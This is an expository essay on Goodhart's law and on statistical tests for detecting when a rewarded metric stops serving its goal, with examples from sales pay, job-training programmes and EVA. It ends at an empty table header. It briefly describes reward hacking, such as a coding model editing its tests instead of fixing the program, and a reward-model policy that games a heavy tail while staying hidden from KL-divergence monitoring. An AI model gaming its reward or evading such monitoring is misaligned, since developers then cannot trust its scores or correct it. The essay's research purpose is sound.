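# Detecting when an optimised metric has lost its link to its original purpose

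## How a metric comes apart from its purpose

People often measure one thing because they care about another that is harder to observe. Schools record test scores because they want pupils to learn. A company that wants useful answers from an AI system trains it to raise a numerical score for each answer. People choose these metrics because they have reason to think a higher number means a better result. That reason can stop holding while everyone keeps raising the number, and the metric's trend may not change when this happens. Economists, management researchers and, more recently, AI safety researchers have studied how to detect the problem.

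A *metric* is a quantity that someone records and uses to judge, reward or select. The *goal* is what people introduced the metric to promote. The *rationale* is the claim that raising the metric serves the goal, along with the conditions under which people expected that claim to hold. These conditions often go unwritten, which causes trouble later. A *proxy* is a metric that people treat as a stand-in for a goal they do not measure directly. The link between a metric and its goal has broken when raising the metric further no longer serves the goal, or harms it.

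*Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014) gives a simple example. A firm wants to know how much each of its sales staff contributes. Client satisfaction is a sensible measure, perhaps because clients who like their salesperson tend to come back, so the firm bases pay on it. Staff then discover that the easy way to please a client is to sell at a low price or give the product away. Satisfaction rises and the firm loses money. The rationale for the measure depended on staff continuing to charge the normal price, a condition nobody had thought to state.

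Giving products away is an example of *gaming*, which means raising the metric by actions that do not serve the goal. *Reward hacking* is when an AI system games the score that its developers use to train or test it. A typical case is a coding model that edits its tests instead of fixing the program. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people, organisations or training procedures push the metric up. In the sales firm, it grows with the share of pay that depends on satisfaction.

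The sales firm is hypothetical, but *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes a close real counterpart. A large bank gave its branch managers incentives to raise customer satisfaction, and was quickly rewarding some of its most unprofitable branches.

The well-known versions of this idea go back about fifty years. The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in the 1970s about how to evaluate social programmes, held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process they wanted to monitor. One of his examples was the American body count in Vietnam, which began as a cautious, checkable estimate of enemy losses and became a score that units tried to raise. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed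 statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The most familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's because it drops the "tend to". Campbell also urged social scientists to study how such corruption comes to light. In one American schooling experiment he cited, it took an outside evaluator to expose it.

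### Four mechanisms

None of these sayings explains how a metric loses its link to its purpose. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the paper's model, a "regulator" (here, the firm) has a goal G that it cannot act on directly, so it acts on a metric M, for instance by accepting only what scores above a threshold.

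The simplest mechanism is *regressional*, in which the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Suppose the firm promotes its ten top scorers. Some of them are excellent and some had cheerful clients that quarter, and a high score is evidence of both. If merit and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a salesperson who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in merit. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also mild, because in this model the people promoted are still better than the rest on average, though by less than their scores suggest. But when luck has a heavier tail than merit, further selection can become useless or even harmful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

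*Extremal* failure comes from pushing the metric into a range that nobody has observed, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose the firm learned that satisfaction correlates with repeat business from branches that scored between 60 and 80 out of 100. A straight line fitted those branches well, but it may bend above 90 because staff now spend whole afternoons on a single client, a demand on their time that was too small to notice in the original range. The relationship can also change outright at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. A satisfaction survey has a similar ceiling, since a delighted client and a merely contented one may both tick ten.

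*Causal* failure begins when the firm intervenes rather than only selecting among things as it found them. Suppose that product knowledge makes staff both better liked and better at selling, and that the firm trains everybody to the same high level. Satisfaction and sales may both improve, but the remaining differences in score reflect other things, such as charm, so the score is much less useful for finding strong sellers. Or the firm may act on something that lies between the goal and the metric. Good service puts clients in a good mood, which affects their answers, so management moves the survey to the end of a free lunch. Scores go up without any change in the service. Most crudely, management may edit the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the firm's own action changes the relationship, so causal failure can occur even if the firm misunderstood nothing beforehand.

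The giveaways belong to the fourth mechanism, the *adversarial* one, in which other people have goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form a "cobra effect", after the (possibly legendary) story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Paying staff for satisfaction adds the metric to their existing goals. They then look for something that affects satisfaction but stayed constant while the firm was comparing satisfaction with profit, such as price, and change it. If everyone charged the list price at that time, the comparison could not show what happens when prices change.

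Adversarial failure can also occur without a bonus. For example, a regional manager who wants her friends to rise in the firm, and knows that head office promotes top scorers, could give them the easiest clients. Head office would then promote her friends while still selecting on satisfaction as before.

Firms often pick a performance measure because it has correlated well with the value of the company. Sloof and van Praag argue that such a correlation cannot show that the measure is suitable for setting pay, because it leaves out distortion that appears only once pay depends on the measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a positive correlation in some reference population does not establish that the policy with the highest expected metric also has the highest expected value. A proxy therefore needs validation under the pressures and interventions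 that it will guide. This is difficult because the pressure usually begins only after someone has adopted the metric.

### Breaks that need no gaming

A metric can also lose its link to its purpose when everyone behaves well. Suppose the sales firm's scheme works as intended. Staff answer the telephone, learn their products and stop being rude, and clients who would have left stay. After a few years, nearly every client who could come back does. Moving the average score from 92 to 95 still takes work and still earns a bonus, but the firm no longer gains anything from it. This problem is easy to overlook because the metric has an excellent record and its rationale was true.

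A metric can also lose its link to its purpose because the world changes. If a rival opens an online shop and clients start to choose by delivery time, a pleasant conversation with a salesperson may stop affecting what they buy. John and colleagues give a general reason to expect such changes to matter. A proxy's designers can consider only a finite set of environments, while the possible future ones are countless, so even random change should tend to weaken the link between proxy and goal. They compare this to a body that gains weight easily, which was once well adapted to an uncertain food supply but is less so where food is plentiful.

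A metric can also lose its link to its purpose because people forget the purpose. In the 2007 essay *Lost Purposes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts a plan carried out by one person with the same plan divided across an organisation. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate and finds none will not stand in the car park opening and shutting the car door, though opening the door was a step in the plan. In a large organisation, an employee may be paid for each door he opens, because doors are easy to count, and he has no stake in whether anybody gets chocolate. Yudkowsky argues that some information and incentive are lost at each link between an action and its consequence. His evidence is mostly anecdotal (Soviet shoe factories, American school testing), but management researchers have found something similar in experiments.

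Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term *surrogation* for when managers lose sight of what a measure was supposed to represent and act as though the measure were the thing itself. At the sales firm, a manager would come to believe that the survey score *is* client satisfaction. The researchers found that managers do this even where the choice that maximises the measure works against the strategy behind it. Incentive pay strengthens the tendency, but it persists after the researchers remove the incentive, so greed is not the whole explanation. Paul Black and colleagues later found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation. But managers who helped select the strategy surrogated less, which fits Yudkowsky's observation that people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves.

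Unlike the other breaks, forgetting a metric's purpose does not by itself change what the score tracks. A firm could forget why it measures satisfaction, and the score could still serve its original purpose for a decade by luck. But the firm would no longer have people who would notice if that changed.

### How general the problem is

John and colleagues try to explain all such cases, from bank bonuses to peacock tails, with a single account. Their central claim is that a pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold. First, feedback is based on the proxy and has consequences for those who produce the proxy. Second, the system is complex enough that some ways of achieving the proxy don't serve the goal, or some ways of serving the goal don't register in the proxy.

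The sales firm meets both conditions. Some work, such as chasing unpaid invoices, helps the firm without affecting satisfaction. Good advice helps both, while giving away products raises only satisfaction. Once pay depends on satisfaction, effort shifts from chasing invoices to giving away products, and it shifts faster if giving things away is easier than giving good advice, as it usually is. This can happen without anyone intending it. Even where the agents are passive, as with random mutation, a process that selects on the proxy will eventually find whatever raises it most efficiently. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the AI literature, that the gap between proxy and goal widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy rather than of anyone's intent.

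The account relies on a conjecture by John and colleagues that the more causally complex a system is, the less likely the best action for the proxy is to also be the best for the goal. They give reasons for believing this but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested it.

John and colleagues also say that pressure towards failure does not always produce failure, and that the divergence is often partial. Their extreme case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting plague paid residents first for dead rats and later for rat tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and people began to farm rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the city's rat population surged. Most cases are much less extreme. A commercial firm that pays its staff to give away its stock will run short of money, and either its managers notice or it goes under. John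 and colleagues expect failure to last longest where whoever sets the metric faces no such pressure, as in some social institutions. Other proxies inflate without losing their information. If every score rises by ten points, for example, the ranking of the staff is unchanged.

A metric can stay linked to its purpose even as the gap between them widens. When the sales firm becomes choosier about whom it promotes, the gap between score and merit grows, but the firm also promotes better people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always lowers performance on the target.

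Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, raises a different objection, that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, the clients who got the free products have no complaint. The problem remains, but anyone who wants to test a metric must first say whose goal they are testing it against.

### What a detector has to tell apart

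A *detector* is any procedure, human or automated, that judges whether a metric's link to its purpose has broken. It can report a sound metric as broken (a *false alarm*) or a broken one as sound (a *miss*). Sloof and van Praag think it likely that people can manipulate every realistic performance measure, so a detector that flagged any distortion would probably flag them all. A metric therefore counts as sound if raising it still serves the goal, even imperfectly.

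Nor is "broken" a single condition. The sales firm could be in any of these positions:

| State of the metric | What is going on at the firm | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Better service raises satisfaction, and satisfied clients buy more | Keep the metric and put up with some noise |
| Never valid | Rich districts have both contented clients and large orders; within any one district, satisfaction predicts nothing | Drop the metric and look for another |
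| Worn out | Satisfaction did bring clients back, until nearly all of them came back or a rival changed what they wanted | Retire the metric, or hold it at its present level |
| Gamed | Staff give products away | Close off the cheap route, or tie less pay to the score |

Economic theory supports the last response. John and colleagues report that in many formal models of pay, the best incentive is weaker when the measure it is tied to can be distorted more. This is one explanation for why so many businesses pay fixed wages.

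In all three faulty states, the firm may see satisfaction rise while profit does not. If the metric has worn out but the firm treats it as gamed, it punishes staff who did what it asked. If staff are gaming the metric but the firm concludes that it is just old, the firm may bring in a new one with the same bonus attached, and staff can game that too. If the metric was never valid, a strict rule against discounts will stop staff from inflating the score, but the score still won't track profit. To tell these cases apart, the firm needs to know whether satisfaction predicted profit before pay depended on it, which actions raised the score afterwards, and what the people who chose the metric expected it to do. It also needs an *independent measure*, a second measurement of the goal with no reward attached.

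## What theory says can and cannot be detected

An independent measure of the goal is expensive and often unavailable. The sales firm may hope to manage without one by studying the satisfaction scores alone or by relying on a correlation it found before the bonus scheme began. Several mathematical models show how much either approach can detect.

### Goal, metric and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ, the *discrepancy*, is whatever else goes into the score. For a salesperson, G is what she contributes to the firm, and ξ covers things like luck and charm. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional mechanism uses the same equation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent strong optimisation as selection, in which the firm keeps the top 10% of scorers, then the top 1%, then the top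 0.1%. They work out how the effect on G depends on the *tails* of G and ξ, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one, since some people have thousands of times the average.

Suppose that G and ξ are independent, and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between metric and goal is then 0.71, whatever the shape of the two distributions. Let G be normal. If ξ is normal too, the expected goal at a score of m is m/2, as in the earlier promotion example. Now give ξ a heavy tail but the same variance (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). The results are quite different at high scores:

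| Score | Expected goal, normal discrepancy | Expected goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With the heavy-tailed discrepancy, the expected value of the goal peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards the average. Someone who scores 10 is probably not much better than a person picked at random.

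A score of 10 could be 5 from the goal and 5 from the discrepancy, or 0.4 from the goal and 9.6 from the discrepancy. If both are normally distributed, the even split is over a billion times more likely, because a value of 9.6 is so improbable. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the uneven split is about 19,000 times more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value returns to its ordinary average as the score threshold rises. If the discrepancy has a very light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound.

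Ordinary data barely distinguish a heavy-tailed discrepancy from a normal one. In both cases about one salesperson in sixty scores above 3, and below that point the heavy-tailed metric looks slightly better. In a firm with 500 sales staff, one person would typically score above 5 if the discrepancy were heavy-tailed, and probably nobody would if it were normal. A careful study of the metric before the scheme began could therefore find a good correlation but miss the heavy tail, which matters most.

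In a more lifelike illustration, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 algorithms that recommend content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already consumed. The metric scored each algorithm as if these shifts were smaller than they were. Across all the algorithms, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest metric achieved less than 2% of the best available value of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a sign that nobody can rule out such behaviour in real recommendation systems, not as evidence that it occurs.

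They also offer a rough guide for heavy-tailed discrepancies. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. I would not rely on these figures, because in another of their examples, where the goal is also heavy-tailed, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million.

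### Weak, strong and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the failure *weak* when the correlation among the top scorers is near zero, so that more selection is useless, and *strong* when the correlation is negative, so that more selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, change the definitions to focus on what happens to the goal itself:

| Case | What happens as selection on the metric tightens |
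|---|---|
| None | The goal approaches its maximum, and the correlation stays positive |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, though the correlation falls to zero |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The two sets of definitions can disagree. The heavy-tailed example above is strong in the older sense, because among extreme scorers the expected goal value falls as the score rises. It is only weak in the newer sense, because that value falls to its average and no further.

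Selecting on the metric can do much more harm if the discrepancy between the metric and the goal depends on the goal. Suppose the salespeople who do the firm most damage also have the most erratic scores. As the firm selects more strictly, a growing share of its top scorers comes from this group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Their discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking its average and spread would not reveal the problem.

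Majka and El-Mhamdi examine another dependent case, in which large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal. In this case, the expected goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. So a lighter tail is reassuring only if the goal and the discrepancy are independent, or nearly so. At the sales firm they probably aren't, since spending time charming clients leaves less time for other things.

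### A falling correlation is not proof of a break

The benign case shows what can go wrong when a detector looks for a break by tracking the correlation between the metric and a trusted measure of the goal, and raises an alarm when it drops. Some detectors for AI training track this correlation over a rolling window.

In the example where everything is normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across all staff, about 0.32 among those who score more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.21 among the top one in 30,000. The relationship between score and goal is the same in all three groups. An extra point of score still goes with an extra half point of goal, and the top scorers are far better than average. The correlation is lower among them because their scores are similar, while their contributions at any given score vary as much as other people's.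 Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Training that moves most of an AI system's outputs into a narrow band of high scores can lower the correlation in the same way.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, the correlation falls to zero in the limit, however the two are related. They also give a formula for how fast it falls, but it describes the extreme limit. At two standard deviations it gives 0.5, while the exact figure is 0.32, so using it to decide how much of a fall is normal would cause false alarms.

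It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real problem. In the heavy-tailed example, the correlation across all staff is also 0.71, even though scores above 3 are a bad sign.

A better measure is the slope, which is how much the goal changes for each extra point of score in the range where people now compete. The slope is one half everywhere in the normal case, but turns negative above 3 in the heavy-tailed case. Slopes at the top are hard to estimate, though, because few people are there and their scores are similar. Even if the sales firm could measure each person's contribution exactly, it would need about 220 people above two standard deviations to reduce the slope's standard error to 0.1, which implies a sales force of nearly 10,000.

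### What the metric's own data leave open

So far somebody has been able to observe the goal, at least in a sample. If the firm has only the satisfaction scores, no number of them can show whether a very high score reflects contribution or luck. Suppose we swap the labels in the heavy-tailed example, so that contributions have the heavy tail, with a few staff bringing in enormous amounts of business, and the discrepancy due to luck is normally distributed. The scores have exactly the same distribution as before, because they are the sum of the same two quantities. But someone who scores 10 now has an expected contribution of 9.6 instead of 0.4, so the firm should promote its top scorer immediately, whereas in the original example it should more or less ignore her score.

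A test that uses only metric data gives the same result in any two situations that produce the same data. If the metric serves its goal in one situation but not in the other, the test is wrong in one of them, and more metric data or a better statistic won't correct the error.

Such a test can still be useful, but only with an assumption about what honest improvement looks like. A test that flags sudden jumps relies on real improvement being gradual, and one that flags scores bunched just above a bonus threshold relies on honest scores running smoothly across it. These assumptions are often reasonable, but the evidence for them has to come from somewhere other than the metric. For example, if the firm retrains its whole sales force in one week, it should expect an honest jump.

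Monitoring behaviour as well as the metric doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a *reward model*, a learned approximation of human preferences. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) can have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score, so a developer who monitored only the divergence would notice almost nothing. If the rewards have a light tail, a small divergence does limit how far the average reward can rise.

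Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tail in two open reward models. When they gave one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the results were ambiguous. Its scores on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and they conclude that the tail is probably light. This is useful evidence, but they measured the tail of the metric, not of the discrepancy. They note that a light-tailed metric can combine a heavy-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, although they consider this unusual. Their reassuring theorems also require independence, which they expect to fail in practice.

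*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the stronger conclusion that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It argues that developers cannot write down their true goal, so they cannot know the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and that goal either. It also argues that the harmful case is a plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the metric leaves unconstrained. It therefore concludes that there should be a principled limit on how hard developers optimise such systems.

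The claim about the breaking point seems right to me for anyone who has no observations of the goal. The claim about the default needs separate support, since someone who cannot observe the tail cannot observe that it is heavy. People can often judge whether a goal is met in particular cases even if they cannot write the goal down, and those judgements may be enough to find a break once it has begun. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke use this approach in their test, which compares the metric with an independent measure before and after the metric becomes a target.

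### A stopping rule and the knowledge it needs

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a rule for when to stop optimising that seems at first to need only the metric. They optimised policies for a proxy reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with increasing optimisation pressure. Because the worlds were simulated, they also knew the true reward.

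Karwowski and colleagues measure harm by the *normalised drop height*. They scale the true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The drop height is the highest true reward at any level of optimisation pressure, minus the true reward at full pressure. If the true reward climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop height is 0.2, and if it never declines, the drop height is zero. They found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, but they generated the rewards at random and mixed them in varying proportions, so this isn't an estimate of how often real metrics fail. The drop height can't be used to detect a break from the metric alone, because calculating it requires the true reward.

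Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat walls, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both the proxy score and the goal score. Eventually the path reaches a wall and has to turn to follow it, and the new direction may make the goal score fall.

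Similarly, while the sales firm's staff have time to spare, they can please clients by answering the telephone faster, and everybody gains. Once their day is full, they can only satisfy clients further by spending less time on something else.

The stopping rule follows from this picture. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ. Each time the path turns at a wall, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of change in behaviour. Once the path points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, further movement would harm at least one possible goal within θ of the proxy. This happens exactly when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times its maximum. So if θ is 30°, optimisation should stop when the rate of gain falls below half its maximum.

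Diminishing returns in the metric are thus the warning sign, but how much they must diminish depends on θ, which is a claim about the goal. The rule also requires an estimate of how far behaviour has changed, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. If the chosen θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

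In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops the process as soon as *any* goal within θ would suffer, although most of them would still benefit from continuing. As a detector, it has no misses when θ is a true upper bound, but it can have many false alarms. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for situations where avoiding a drop is essential.

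### When maximising a proxy does harm

In Kwa and colleagues' selection model, a heavy-tailed discrepancy between the metric and the goal returns the goal's expected value to its average but does not push it lower. They assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so a high score does not reduce the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a discussion of the same result, explains that this assumption was deliberate, because earlier work had already covered cases where pursuing one objective uses up what another needs.

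In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a model of that earlier kind. People value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In their example, the attributes for a content recommendation platform are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feasible outcome sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20.

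Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. Maximising it brings revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero (if neither can go below zero), for a total of about 14. If the platform began with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total first rises and then falls below its starting point.

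Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If any of a missing attribute were left, the optimiser could take a little more and use it to increase something in the proxy. They also show when this must be bad overall. Their result assumes a mathematical condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that nobody can raise or lower any attribute indefinitely without running out of resources or making the total value unacceptably low. Under this condition, optimising an incomplete proxy can do arbitrarily great harm, provided that the missing attributes can fall far enough.

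In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. The result depends heavily on the proviso about how far attributes can fall, and in practice the floor may be high enough to prevent harm. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. Maximising happiness leaves them with a state worth about 4.25, which is a loss if they started with 3 of each, worth 6 in total, but a slight gain if they started with 2 of each, worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The compactness condition also excludes any true value with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in such cases too.

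Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best possible state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best outcome, though it may still improve on the status quo. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds when some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

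The sales firm could check Actual Balance before it introduces a bonus. It would list the things the business depends on that satisfaction scores leave out, such as prices and paid invoices, and ask whether it could tolerate losing any of them entirely. No amount of client satisfaction makes up for prices of zero, so the condition holds and the firm knows that it must not push the metric to the limit. The check requires understanding the business but no data about scores. However, the firm learns only that pushing the metric would eventually do harm, not whether that happens at a score of 85 or 99. Neth points out that the decline could even start immediately.

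His example also shows that whether an outcome counts as harm depends on what it is compared with. People who began with 2 of each are 0.25 better off than before, but about 2.4 worse off than in the best state they could have reached. Neth calls the shortfall from the best state *ideal proxy loss* and the shortfall from the starting state *actual proxy loss*. Karwowski and colleagues' drop height uses a third baseline, the best point the process passed through. A metric can look fine against one baseline and bad against another, so anyone who reports a broken link should say which baseline they used.

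Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least. Neth objects that this requires measuring how much every attribute matters, and people who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He prefers optimising the proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling.

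It is hard to know whether optimising a metric has begun to reduce the true value. Neth notes that some of what people value may be impossible to measure, that harm can arrive long after the optimisation that caused it, and that the true value can fall for unrelated reasons. In a recession, the sales firm's profit might drop even though its satisfaction scheme was the only thing keeping clients from leaving. A rule of stopping the scheme whenever profit falls would then end it while the firm still needed it.

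## Comparing a metric with an independent measure before and after it becomes a target

A recession can lower the sales firm's profit, but it doesn't usually change which staff are the most valuable. If the people with the happiest clients brought in the most business before the bonus but not after it, the bonus is a more likely cause than the economy. Courty and Marschke (2008) turned this idea into a statistical test in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*.

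### How the test works

The firm first measures how closely satisfaction and contribution go together while pay does not depend on satisfaction. It then introduces the bonus, or raises an existing one relative to the rest of the pay scheme, and later measures the association again. Sloof and van Praag state two criteria for reading the result:

- If the correlation between metric and goal falls, the metric is distorted.
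- If the covariance between them falls, and overall incentives have not weakened, people are gaming the metric.

Covariance is how much two quantities vary together in their original units. Dividing it by the standard deviation of each quantity gives the correlation.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a satisfaction score is service quality plus luck, and a contribution is service quality plus some unrelated luck. Service quality and both kinds of luck each have a variance of 1. After the firm introduces the bonus, staff also raise their scores with a trick. Some use it far more than others, which adds 2 to the variance of the scores. Good and bad servers are equally likely to use it. The trick might be begging clients to tick ten, which costs the firm nothing, or giving products away, which costs the firm a quarter of a point of contribution for each extra point of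 score.

| Situation | Correlation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Staff beg for high scores | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Staff give products away | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Begging adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to contribution, so only the correlation falls. Giveaways raise the score and lower the contribution, so the covariance falls too. A steady covariance therefore shows that staff aren't doing this kind of damage, but they may still be behaving badly in other ways. The condition about incentives is needed because staff who have less to gain may also put less effort into good service, which could lower the covariance even if nobody is gaming the scores.

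Correlation can also fall because of range restriction, so the firm should use the test to check the slope too. In the example, range restriction alone would have left the slope at its original 0.5, but it drops to 0.25 with begging and to about 0.13 with giveaways.

The earlier working paper, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), used "gaming" for any unintended response. In a later chapter on government performance measures, Courty and Marschke separate these responses by the harm they cause, because the remedies differ. If staff only inflate the figures, the organisation can reduce the reward to match, provided it knows about the inflation. If they waste resources or harm the goal, it should stop them from doing so. If they do useful work in the wrong proportions, as when teachers neglect citizenship because no test covers it, the usual remedy is to add more detailed measures or a supervisor's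 judgement.

The test's main advantage is that it can detect gaming without anyone knowing how staff do it. Staff know far more than head office about how to raise their own scores, so a list of suspected tricks will always be incomplete. The test instead checks whether the tricks have changed the association between the metric and the independent measure. The firm must have measured the goal before the bonus began, which many organisations don't think to do.

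A high correlation before the metric becomes a target is not enough to show that the metric will still serve its purpose afterwards. Sloof and van Praag cite the economist George Baker, who argued that what matters is whether a manager's *actions* affect the metric in the same way as they affect the value of the firm. Two quantities can rise and fall together for years just because both depend on the state of the market. According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), the testing specialists Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton similarly showed that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using the test for accountability.

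### Job training in the United States

Courty and Marschke applied their test to a large federal programme under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. Local agencies trained people to improve their skills and later earnings. The government judged the agencies mainly by how many trainees had a job on the day they formally left the programme, and gave awards to agencies that beat a set standard.

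An agency had up to 90 days after training ended to report that a trainee had left. It immediately reported trainees who had jobs, and waited to report the others in case they found work. Courty and Marschke found that this raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without any improvement in the training.

Agencies could also improve their figures at the end of the year by choosing when to report unemployed trainees. Suppose the standard is 60%, and an agency has reported 100 trainees, 66 of them in work, with 20 unemployed trainees not yet reported. It can report 10 of the 20, meet the standard exactly, and carry the other 10 over to next year. If it has already missed the standard, it gains by reporting all 20 immediately, because it has lost this year's award and they would only lower next year's figures. Courty and Marschke found that agencies' behaviour fitted this pattern.

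Courty and Marschke found evidence that these moves did harm, even though they look like bookkeeping. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June had smaller earnings gains. Agencies that manipulated their reporting dates more also produced smaller gains.

Around 1990 the government switched to measuring trainees' employment and earnings three months after they left the programme. Courty and Marschke compared the new measures before and after this change. They report "some evidence consistent with the hypothesis" that the measures became less correlated with the programme's true goal once rewards depended on them. Sloof and van Praag describe this as weak support for distortion, and the study is better known for its method than for its result. The correlation may have fallen because agencies offered "quick fixes",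 such as transport allowances, that kept people in work until the day of measurement.

The same reform shows why officials need to check a metric against the goal before dropping it. Officials also abolished a measure of cost per trainee who found work, because they believed, correctly, that it discouraged longer training. But Marschke found that agencies responded by offering more classroom vocational training, which produced the smallest earnings gains of the main types of training. The cost measure had discouraged agencies from offering it, so removing the measure offset the benefit of the switch to later measurement.

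### Economic Value Added

The government imposed its new measures on all the training agencies, whereas companies choose their own. Sloof and van Praag adapted the test to account for this difference. They studied Economic Value Added (EVA), a firm's operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. The consultancy Stern Stewart trademarked the measure, and many American companies began basing executive bonuses on it in the mid-1990s.

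Sloof and van Praag measured the metric by the yearly change in a simplified EVA, which they calculated from company accounts, and the goal by shareholder returns relative to the S&P 500. They calculated the correlation between the two for each firm over the eight or ten years before adoption and the same number of years afterwards.

A direct comparison of the two periods would be misleading, because a board is more likely to adopt EVA if it has recently tracked the firm's share price well. Part of that record is luck, which won't last, so the correlation should fall after adoption through *regression to the mean*, even if nobody games the metric. The data showed this selection effect. Over the eight years before adoption, the correlation averaged 0.30 among adopters and 0.01 among similar firms that never adopted EVA.

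Sloof and van Praag therefore used two control groups. The first contained firms of similar size in the same industry, to allow for changes in the economy. The second contained firms whose correlation had been as high as the adopters' before adoption, and which should regress toward the mean by about as much. For each group, they subtracted the change among the controls from the change among the adopters, a method known as *difference-in-differences*.

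| Control group and period | Adopters, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
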